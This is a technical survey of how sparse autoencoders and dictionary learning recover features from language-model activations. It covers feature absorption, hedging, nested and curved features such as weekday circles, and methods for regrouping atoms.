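A generalisation bound limits how much worse a fitted model does on new data than on its training data. Maurer and Pontil (2010), in *K-Dimensional Coding Schemes in Hilbert Spaces*, proved one for sparse coding. Suppose the data points and the $K$ atoms have length at most 1, and the absolute values of each point's coefficients sum to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected squared error of every such dictionary exceeds its average error on $m$ training points by no more than

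$$\frac{K}{\sqrt m}\Big(14 + \tfrac12\sqrt{\ln(16m)}\Big) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound holds for every dictionary at once, so it applies to whichever one an algorithm finds. It also implies that the dictionary with the lowest training error does nearly as well on new data as the best dictionary of its size.

With 100 atoms and 100 million points, the bound is about 0.16, on a scale where the error can't exceed 1. For a dictionary the size of an SAE it is useless: with 16,384 atoms, it drops below 1 only after about 74 billion points. Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square root of the number of atoms, but also with the dimension of the data. For the same 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, with coefficients that sum to at most 10, it limits the extra error to about 0.42 after 500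 million points. (This is the unsquared error, for data points of length 1.)

Both bounds hold for data from any source, including pure noise, so a dictionary that fits new data as well as its training data may still contain no real feature. Vainsencher and colleagues treat the recovery of a true dictionary as a separate question.

They also describe dictionary learning as clustering in which several locations represent each point. If each point may use only one atom, with a coefficient of exactly 1, sparse coding becomes k-means clustering. The atoms are then cluster centres, which can summarise data well without being causes of it.

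Dorrell shows that ordinary sparse coding also becomes a kind of clustering when there are many atoms. If a point uses two atoms, a single atom pointing directly at it can reconstruct it equally well with a smaller penalty, as the diagonal atom did in the earlier three-atom example. In the limit, every ray of data (a half-line starting from the fitted offset) gets its own atom. Dorrell trained a 30-atom dictionary on points arranged in a cross, and only four atoms were ever active, one for each arm. If a single variable is active more than half the time, the best dictionary gives it two atoms, one for values above the median and another, pointing the opposite way, for values below it.

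### Nested features

Suppose feature $P$ marks text that mentions an animal and feature $C$ marks text that mentions a dog. $P$ occurs in 30 percent of inputs and $C$ in 10 percent, always together with $P$. A dictionary with the true atoms $P$ and $C$ uses $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$ atoms per input on average.

Now suppose the atom $P + C$ replaces $C$. The 20 percent of inputs with $P$ alone use the atom $P$, and the 10 percent with both features use only $P + C$. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the average number of active atoms falls to 0.3. The usual penalty on the size of the coefficients also falls. If $P$ and $C$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and every atom must have length one, the average sum of coefficients goes from 0.4 to $0.2 + 0.1\sqrt2 \approx 0.34$. The false dictionary therefore scores better, and more data will not change that.

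In the false dictionary, the atom that points along $P$ is active only for animals other than dogs. An analyst who looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly would see cats, horses and birds, and might reasonably label it "animal".

The substitution works only because $C$ never occurs without $P$. If it did, the atoms $P$ and $P + C$ could not reconstruct $C$ alone with non-negative coefficients. Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no atom is active only when another atom is active. A dictionary can satisfy this by splitting "dog" into one atom per breed, or by keeping a "dog" atom that is inactive for breeds that have their own atoms. The absence of nested atoms in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a hierarchy. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of atoms in an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found no violations on text like its training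 data. Violations did appear on French and German text and on computer code. For example, an atom for French loan words, which is rarely active in English, was active in French whenever a certain grammatical atom was.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure feature absorption and reproduced it with four planted features in 50 dimensions. One feature occurred in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When all four were independent, an SAE with four atoms recovered them perfectly. When one of the rare features could occur only with the common one, the rare feature's atom became the sum of the two features' directions, and the common feature's atom did not activate when the rare feature was present. The other two atoms were unaffected.

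They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One SAE had an atom that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1). But this atom was inactive on the word "short", and an atom specific to that word was active instead. To find the model's own "starts with S" direction, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations. The "short" atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main atom's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the direction.

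Deleting the "short" atom's contribution had by far the largest effect on how well the model named the word's first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe direction from the atom. This is stronger evidence than the similarity alone because it shows that the model was using the absorbed part.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more atoms and in those with fewer atoms active at a time. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only cases where the main atom is completely inactive and a single other atom has a dominant effect. It also covers only spelling and the earlier layers of the model.

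Nested features can collapse in the opposite direction too, with one shared atom replacing several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption, and calculate when it pays. Suppose that $k$ related features, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together, and that each active atom costs $\lambda$. Separate atoms cost $k\lambda$ and leave no error. A shared "fruit" atom costs only $\lambda$, but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2$ for each feature, where $\alpha$ is the size of the part specific to it. The shared atom is cheaper when

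$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three active features and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. If only one of the features is active at a time, using the shared atom never lowers the objective.

### Too few atoms

Absorption needs an atom for each feature. With fewer atoms than features, the reconstruction error itself favours the wrong direction. Suppose a dictionary with no offset has only one atom for the animal and dog features. An atom along $P$ leaves an average squared error of 0.1, because it misses $C$ in 10 percent of inputs. But the atom with the lowest error is

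$$0.92\,P + 0.38\,C,$$

which is tilted 22.5 degrees towards $C$ and has an error of 0.059. The sparsity penalty does not correct the tilt, because $C$ never occurs without $P$ and the tilted atom is active on exactly the same inputs.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this mixing "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*. They trained single-atom SAEs on data with two planted features. When the features were independent, the atom matched the more common one, although the offset picked up some of the other. When the features were nested, the atom included both. When they were positively correlated but not nested, a strong enough sparsity penalty could prevent the mixing, because the mixed atom was active slightly more often. When they were negatively correlated, the atom included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help.

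The true features of a language model are unknown, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 atoms to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old atoms moved along the directions of the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions, and trained an unexpanded copy on the same text for comparison. On Gemma-2-2B, the old atoms moved most in dictionaries with 4,096 atoms or fewer, and the movement was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, they added a single atom that responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old atom that lost the most of the new atom's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often found in such links.

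These measurements show that old atoms contained parts of directions that later got their own atoms, but not that the new atoms are correct, because those can also be mixtures. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption more common, so no size avoids both.

Allowing too few active atoms has a similar effect, even if the dictionary is large enough. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with 11 active atoms recovered the features. One limited to five mixed them, but its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Mixing reduces the error because an atom that includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own can partly reconstruct them without another active atom.

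They also prove that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training that starts from it will move away. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active atoms and preferring the SAE with the lower error. When the limit is too low, this comparison would rank the true dictionary below a false one.

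The right number of active atoms is hard to determine for a language model. In the synthetic data, the average similarity between atoms was lowest at the true number. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity rose sharply below about 200 active atoms, and small groups of atoms classified text best at around 200. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too few. But the curves for some layers are nearly flat over a wide range. In the earlier work on absorption, the first-letter atoms were cleanest at roughly 25 to 100 active atoms, depending on the layer, though the paper warns against treating that as an optimum. There may be no single right number for all the features in a model.

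### Atoms for combinations

Atoms can also stand for combinations of features that are not nested. Suppose each image shows one object, whose colour and shape are chosen independently from ten colours and ten shapes. The true dictionary has 20 atoms, two of which are active for each image. A dictionary with 100 atoms can instead have one for each pair, such as "blue square" or "red triangle", with only one active for each image. If the features are perpendicular unit vectors, the sum of coefficients falls from 2 to $\sqrt2$.

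*Tree SAE* (2026) notes that such composed atoms can reconstruct the data as well as the separate ones do, with fewer atoms active. Leask and colleagues cite Anders and colleagues (2024), who found composed atoms in small toy models. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes composed atoms to factors that often occur together. With enough atoms, though, the combinations need not be frequent. In the example above, each pairing of colour and shape appears in only 1 percent of images.

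The example depends on every feature having a fixed strength. If the strength of "blue" varies separately from the strength of "square", the points for blue squares no longer lie along one direction, and a single atom can't reconstruct them exactly. Varied strengths also weaken the case for absorption in the animal example. The data can therefore favour the true atoms, but only if the feature strengths vary independently enough.

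### Nested dictionaries as a repair

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The method trains several dictionaries of increasing size at once. Each smaller dictionary consists of the first atoms of the next larger one and must reconstruct the input on its own. This is meant to put general features in the small dictionaries and specific ones in the later atoms.

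In the animal example, let the inner dictionary contain one atom and the full dictionary two. Under absorption, the inner atom $P$ is inactive on inputs with both features, and the inner dictionary has an average squared error of 0.2. If $P$ were active whenever an animal is mentioned, this error would be 0.1, so the inner reconstruction loss penalizes absorption. But the tilted atom reduces the error further, to 0.059. Because the inner dictionary has too few atoms, the repair replaces absorption with hedging.

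Chanin and colleagues propose balancing absorption against hedging. In the parent's atom, absorption makes the encoder's weight for the child feature negative and hedging makes it positive, so some weighting of the inner reconstruction should make the two cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect atoms. For Gemma-2-2B they used five nested dictionaries with 128 to 32,768 atoms, and gave each one about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than both a standard SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several measures, including classification with a few atoms. However, two measures that should have agreed implied different weights, and they could not explain why. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every feature. They could recognise the right weight in the toy model because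 they knew the true features, but the true features of a language model are not known.

Another remedy is to penalise atoms for being similar, as the SAE variant OrtSAE does. This would help in the animal example, because $P$ and $P + C$ have a cosine similarity of 0.71 while $P$ and $C$ are perpendicular. But if the true features were similar, the penalty would push their atoms apart. *C²R* (2026) proposes an adaptive penalty instead, partly because a uniform one can prevent atoms for rare features from forming.

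### Tests with planted features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test in which the true features are known. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child could be active only if its parent was, and siblings were never active together. They also added weak correlations between features and varied how strongly each feature was active. They trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 200 million samples.

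Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best but reconstructed the data poorly. Their atoms had an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained with labels. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active atoms one after another, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, their reconstruction improved but their atoms got worse. Stronger correlations between features also improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1 scores, as hedging would predict.

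More variation in feature strength brought the atoms closer to the true directions, which fits the argument about blue squares. It also lowered F1 scores, because weakly active features are hard to distinguish from interference from other features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the design and training of SAEs, since the planted features were linear by construction, but the small number of atoms also contributes. With four times as many features as atoms, some mixing lowers the reconstruction error whatever the training method, so a better optimiser alone can't close the gap. They chose this width because they expect SAEs to have fewer atoms than a real language model has features. The probes also had an advantage, because they learned from labels that no SAE receives.

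Recovery can fail even when features are uncorrelated. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on data with planted independent features, and three failed to recover them, even though good reconstruction was possible.

### What shape a concept can have

The arguments about absorption and hedging concern the objective, but the encoder also imposes restrictions, because it determines the region of activation space where each atom can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what these regions imply about the concepts an SAE can find.

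A ReLU encoder sets negative values to zero, so each atom is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. An atom can match a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. JumpReLU, a variant with an adjustable threshold, has the same limitation. A TopK encoder keeps only the $k$ largest values, so whether an atom is active depends on the other atoms, and its region can be narrower. This suits concepts that lie at different angles, but it relies on the assumption that every concept needs the same number of atoms.

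Suppose three equally large clusters lie on a line at 1, 2 and 3. If an atom in a ReLU encoder is active for the whole middle cluster, it must also be active for at least one of the others. As a detector of the middle cluster, it then has a precision of at most ½ and an F1 score of at most 0.67.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters in two dimensions, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms had an F1 score of 1 on a separable cluster but at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK atoms did somewhat poorly on both, although the best one captured the separable cluster quite well.

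In a second experiment, five clusters each occupied between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no small $k$ suited all five. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted by using more atoms for the higher-dimensional clusters. Different SAEs can therefore fail on different concepts in the same data, and a concept missing from one SAE may still be present in the network.

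The researchers also designed SpaDE, an encoder without either restriction. It activates atoms according to the distance between the input and a learned location for each atom, and the coefficients always sum to one. SpaDE's best atoms had an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster in two dimensions. They also matched the parts of speech perfectly in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar. On activations from the image model DINOv2, SpaDE had the best scores of the four encoders.

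These tests somewhat favour SpaDE because their concepts are mutually exclusive clusters, which a distance-based encoder is well suited to finding. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping concepts may behave differently, and that SpaDE can split a concept into special cases. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a choice between treating concepts as directions, which add up, and treating them as points, which mark locations. In the animal example, the data have three locations: no animal, an animal other than a dog, and a dog. SpaDE can fit the data perfectly with one atom at each location, but then no atom stands for "animal", as also happens under absorption.

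## Sparse dictionaries with curved features

Sparse coding needs several atoms to represent a feature whose values lie along a curve. A circle is the easiest case to calculate.

### Atoms around a circle

Suppose the data are spread evenly around the unit circle, the dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced atoms and no offset, and only one atom may be active at a time. A point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest atom gets the coefficient $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. No point is further than $\pi/n$ from an atom, so the mean squared error is

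$$\frac12 - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n} \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}.$$

The error is 0.182 for four atoms, 0.050 for eight and 0.013 for 16. Doubling the number of atoms cuts the error to about a quarter, so a larger dictionary can always reduce it further by putting more atoms on the circle. Covering a feature manifold with many atoms that each respond to one region of it is called tiling.

Rotating all the atoms together leaves the error unchanged, so minimizing the error does not determine a unique set of atoms. ICA has the same problem with spherical data, where it can return any set of axes. Two training runs can end with different atoms and equally good reconstructions, which is one way a dictionary can depend on its random seed.

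Three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct the circle exactly if two atoms may be active at once with non-negative coefficients, because every point is then a weighted sum of the two neighbouring atoms it lies between. The reconstruction stays exact if all three atoms are rotated together. If the circle represented hue, one run could therefore return atoms for red, green and blue, and another could return yellow, cyan and magenta.

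Perfect reconstruction does not remove the incentive to add atoms, because the usual penalty on the size of the coefficients keeps falling. When each point uses its two neighbouring atoms, the coefficients sum to an average of

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

which is 1.65 for three atoms, 1.27 for four, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 16. The sum can't go below 1, because the atoms and the data points all have length one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with this kind of penalty on a circle. The SAEs tiled it, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of atoms.

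### Curves in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for curved features by grouping SAE atoms that point in similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The days and months did the same in Mistral 7B, a larger model. The reconstructions usually varied most with the strength of the feature, which changed the radius of the circle, so the overall shape was closer to a cone.

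They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. A plane found by grouping atoms worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled activations. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this task.

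The spacing along a curve can also carry information. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe a feature as a set of values with distances between them. They prove that if the cosine similarity between the representations of nearby values falls with distance in a regular way, then lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between the values. In GPT-2, the years lie along a curve in almost perfect order. Distances along the curve correlate at 0.99 with distances on a logarithmic scale of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

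Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after an evenly spaced one failed, and their data had already passed through an SAE, so the exact spacing is weaker evidence than the order. They also conjecture that the sparsity penalty makes atoms trace such curves, and that this explains much of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad atom with several narrow ones.

### A ring or seven points

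Activations for the days of the week can form a circle even if the points between neighbouring days represent nothing. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days and moved activations along it at an early layer. The model's output changed very little near each day and quickly in between. When they did the same at a late layer, as earlier work had done, the output changed more smoothly.

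Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday towards the previous or next day, which suggested a continuous circle of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the circle's plane, in the direction that separates early from late times, changed it by one to two hours.

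When it was unclear which of two days a sentence referred to, the activation stayed at the angle of one of them and moved towards the centre, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the activations at first looked widely scattered, but they formed seven clusters once the researchers removed the shift that each context caused in all seven days.

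If the data fill the circle evenly, seven atoms with one active at a time leave an error of 0.064 however they are rotated, so the data don't favor any rotation. If the data are seven points instead, placing one atom on each point leaves no error, and rotating the atoms halfway to the next point raises the error to 0.19. The data then determine the atoms, and an atom for Tuesday would be a correctly recovered feature.

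Weekdays suit this interpretation well because there are only seven, each with its own word. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work, and they note that low sensitivity to small changes may not always identify the activations a model normally produces.

### Common curves and rare features

Every atom that an SAE places on a curve is unavailable for another feature. Michaud and colleagues treat this as an allocation problem. Feature $i$ occurs in a fraction $p_i$ of the inputs, receives $n_i$ atoms and causes a loss $L_i(n_i)$ when it occurs. The best SAE with $N$ atoms then minimises

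$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

The model assumes that each atom represents only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces, so it leaves out absorption and hedging. If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, one atom is enough for each, and the SAE finds the $N$ most common features.

For curved features, they assume two power laws. Frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank, and the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. In the best allocation, one more atom reduces the total loss equally wherever it goes, which gives

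$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to $N$, and the total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of features grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features, and the most common feature uses about a third of the atoms. The loss follows a power law in both regimes, so a smooth scaling curve does not show whether the SAE is using extra atoms to find new features.

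A single curved feature can cause the problem. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and gave every other feature a single direction. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features, because almost all the other atoms represented the manifold. Comparing the benefit of one more atom on the manifold with that of one more rare feature also gives about 3 million features for $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.1.

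### Why the problem may not arise

Michaud and colleagues also report evidence against their own concern. SAEs trained on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions could use at least 10,000 atoms before the loss levelled off, with $\beta$ around 0.05. But when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about $2d$ atoms for a manifold in $d$ dimensions. The SAEs probably used one atom for each direction along each axis, or four for a circle. Real features may well vary in this way, since Engels and colleagues found that their circles' radius changed with the strength of the feature.

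The encoder is a likely reason for the difference. At any radius, adding atoms reduces the sum of the coefficients, so the objective still favours tiling. But a ReLU atom is active only on one side of a flat boundary. If that boundary is 0.4 from the centre, the atom is active within 37 degrees of its direction at a radius of 0.5 and within 78 degrees at a radius of 2, so it cannot cover the same narrow arc at both radii. In a TopK encoder without offsets, the radius does not affect which atoms are active. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, so their result may not extend to TopK.

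Their estimates of $\alpha$ for real SAEs are uncertain. They measured how quickly activation frequencies fall with rank in two public SAEs from Google, found slopes of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, and inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and the SAEs would be on the harmless side of the threshold. Absorption and tiling could also distort the measured frequencies. A more speculative estimate, based on how a language model's loss falls with its size, puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

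If atoms tile a manifold densely, neighbouring atoms should point in almost the same direction. On a circle, neighbours reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 once there are 26 atoms. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Michaud and colleagues found at most 10 to 100 atoms this close to another. In the SAE they examined further, the nearest neighbour of each such atom was never active in 250 million tokens, so these pairs were not tiling anything. They found many more close pairs in an image model, but these may be duplicates. They conclude that they do not know which regime real SAEs are in, because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or the shapes of real feature manifolds.

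### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* asks how SAEs represent manifolds when several are present in the same input. It models an activation as a sum of points, one from each active manifold:

$$x = \sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ is the small set of active manifolds, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$ and $f_i$ places it in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, this is the ordinary sparse coding model. The researchers use the sum as a test case and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

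An SAE captures a manifold if one small group of atoms reconstructs every point on it. The group may have no more atoms than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions, which is two for a circle and three for a sphere. The coefficients then change smoothly as a point moves along the manifold.

With more atoms, the SAE can instead tile the manifold in one of two ways. In shattering, different atoms are active in different regions, with little overlap. In dilution, several atoms are active at every point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. A diluted manifold uses many more atoms than its dimension requires, and no small group of them accounts for all of it.

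Suppose the manifold lies in a flat $k$-dimensional space, the dictionary contains $k$ atoms that span exactly this space, and every two atoms in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. The paper proves that if the SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$, an idealised decoder captures it with an error proportional to $\lambda$. The similarity limit is ⅓ for a circle and ⅕ for a sphere.

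The theorem assumes that the right atoms exist and does not show that training finds them. Its idealised decoder also selects atoms with an algorithm that SAEs do not use, and allows negative coefficients, which SAEs generally do not. Two atoms with non-negative coefficients cannot cover a circle centred on the SAE's offset. Three can, but atoms 120 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of $-0.5$, which violates the theorem's limit on similarity between atoms. Tiling the circle densely also violates the limit, because neighbouring atoms are too similar. An ordinary SAE therefore cannot meet the theorem's conditions even for a simple circle.

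### Forty-eight synthetic manifolds

The researchers tested these ideas on 48 manifolds of known shape, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, rolled-up sheets, helices, disks and line segments. They rescaled the manifolds to the same average size, placed each in a random subspace of 128 dimensions, and made 2 million data points by adding points from four manifolds at a time. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active.

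The capture score measures how much of a manifold's known contribution remains when only the few atoms that best match it are kept. The score peaked when about four atoms could be active. Unrelated manifolds shared atoms when fewer could be active, and when many more could be, redundant atoms were active at every point and each one became less specific.

A peak at four active atoms is lower than the definition of capture would suggest. The manifolds need 2.6 atoms each on average, so capturing four manifolds at once would take 10 or 11 active atoms. With four active atoms, an SAE has about one per manifold, so the peak probably reflects partial reconstruction. In the paper's other measurements, atoms group most clearly by manifold when about 8 to 16 are active.

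SpaDE's atoms mark locations, so mixtures cause a different problem. The paper proves that when two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces are always active together, atoms that tile the data lie close to sums of one point from each manifold. It also proves that these atoms cannot lie close to either manifold alone unless the other's contribution can be very small. With independent colours and shapes, for example, every atom would mark a combination such as "blue square".

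### Five kinds of SAE on Llama

To study a real model, the researchers trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: a standard one with a penalty on coefficient size, JumpReLU, TopK, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active atoms over a batch of inputs. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the main analysis included only SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

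They collected activations for concepts such as temperature, age, colour, days and years, and measured the explained variance with increasing numbers of atoms. It kept rising well after the number of atoms exceeded each manifold's dimension, then levelled off. They conclude that none of the SAEs allocates a compact group of atoms to a manifold, and that the result is usually dilution.

This conclusion is less certain than in the benchmark, because nobody knows a manifold's true contribution to a real activation. Some of the extra atoms may describe other differences between the prompts. The weekday prompts, for example, also varied the time of day, which Gupta and colleagues found to lie almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The published curve also averages over manifolds and kinds of SAE, so it could hide a case in which one kind captures one manifold well.

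Individual atoms did respond to limited parts of a manifold. For the weekdays, different atoms dominated near different days, and the boundaries between their regions depended on the type of encoder. For the years, most SAEs had some atoms that carried information about the decade and others that responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years. The paper describes the years as a helix. If the helix makes one turn per decade, an atom that responds to the last digit covers one side of the helix rather than one continuous stretch.

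The researchers suggest that tiling also explains why changing a single atom often steers a model badly. On the unit circle, adding one unit of an atom to a point 90 degrees away gives a point 1.41 from the centre, which is off the circle. The model's output did change smoothly when they used many directions at once to move activations along a path between the averages for neighbouring values of a concept. This shows that the path affects behaviour, but the weekday experiments suggest that a point on it need not represent an intermediate value.

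### Regrouping atoms by co-activation

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, an analyst has to work out which atoms belong together, and similarity between atoms is an unreliable guide. For example, a circle can be represented by four atoms 90 degrees apart, where each point is a combination of the two atoms nearest to it. Neighbouring atoms then have a cosine similarity of zero, the same as atoms for unrelated features, and opposite atoms have a similarity of $-1$.

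The atoms' activity is more informative. Suppose the circle feature occurs in 1 percent of inputs, spread evenly over all angles. Each atom is then active in 0.5 percent of inputs, and each neighbouring pair is active together in 0.25 percent, 100 times the rate for independent atoms. Opposite atoms are never active together, but detecting this takes a lot of data because even independent atoms would be active together in only about 25 of every million inputs.

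Simple counts of joint activity can mislead, because two features may occur together for reasons unrelated to any manifold, and atoms that are active almost everywhere overlap with all the others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* therefore records only whether each atom is active ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = -1$) and fits an Ising model, a model from physics for variables with two states:

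$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each atom is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the dependence between two atoms given the state of all the others, and it is zero if they are conditionally independent. Couplings should be positive for captured manifolds, whose atoms are active together, and negative for shattered ones, whose atoms replace one another. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings, as in the four-atom example. The method searches for groups of atoms with strong couplings of either sign.

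The researchers compared grouping methods on the three best atoms for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). The Ising couplings, and the probability that one atom is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them. The test used only nine atoms and no numerical score, so it gives little evidence of how often each method succeeds.

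Cosine similarity did work for Engels and colleagues, perhaps because of how they used it. Their simplest method links every pair of atoms whose similarity exceeds a threshold, then groups atoms connected by a chain of links. Seven atoms evenly spaced on a circle have a similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, so a threshold of 0.5 puts all seven in one group even though atoms on opposite sides point in nearly opposite directions. With the same threshold, none of the four atoms in the example above would be linked. The method can therefore recover a curve covered by many closely spaced atoms but miss one captured by only a few.

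On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody was looking for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. The researchers still call such regrouping a workaround. In a diluted manifold, many atoms respond to several things at once, and the mixed couplings do not form well-defined groups, so an extra check for low-dimensional structure is needed. The Ising model may also be misspecified, since it contains only pairwise links.

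### Fitting surfaces directly

Another approach replaces directions with quadratic functions. In a bilinear autoencoder, each learned feature, or latent, has the value $z = x^\top W x$ for some matrix $W$. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of the unit circle, a single latent can compute

$$z = (w_1^\top x)^2 + (w_2^\top x)^2,$$

which equals 1 at every point on the circle. This is the energy from independent subspace analysis, so the choice of rotation within the plane no longer matters.

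This latent detects the circle but not the position on it, which the analyst has to find by projecting the data onto the plane. The autoencoder reconstructs the products $x_ix_j$ of the coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. On the unit circle, this latent accounts for only half of the sum of the squares of these products, and the rest requires two more latents. The products are also the same for $x$ and $-x$, so they do not distinguish opposite points on a circle centred on the origin.

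Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained such models on activations from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They looked for latents that interacted strongly, combined them in groups of ten and plotted the activations along the three most important directions of each group. Roughly half of the 50 or so groups they inspected showed some nonlinear structure, such as an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. They had chosen groups likely to contain such structure and judged the plots by eye, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common curves are in the model as a whole.

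A later version learns the groups during training. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) let each latent combine several squared projections but limited the total number of combinations. On Qwen 3.5, these latents reconstructed activations better than single-projection latents, and five dimensions were enough to describe most of them well. Removing the limit improved the reconstruction further, but the latents spread over most of the available dimensions.

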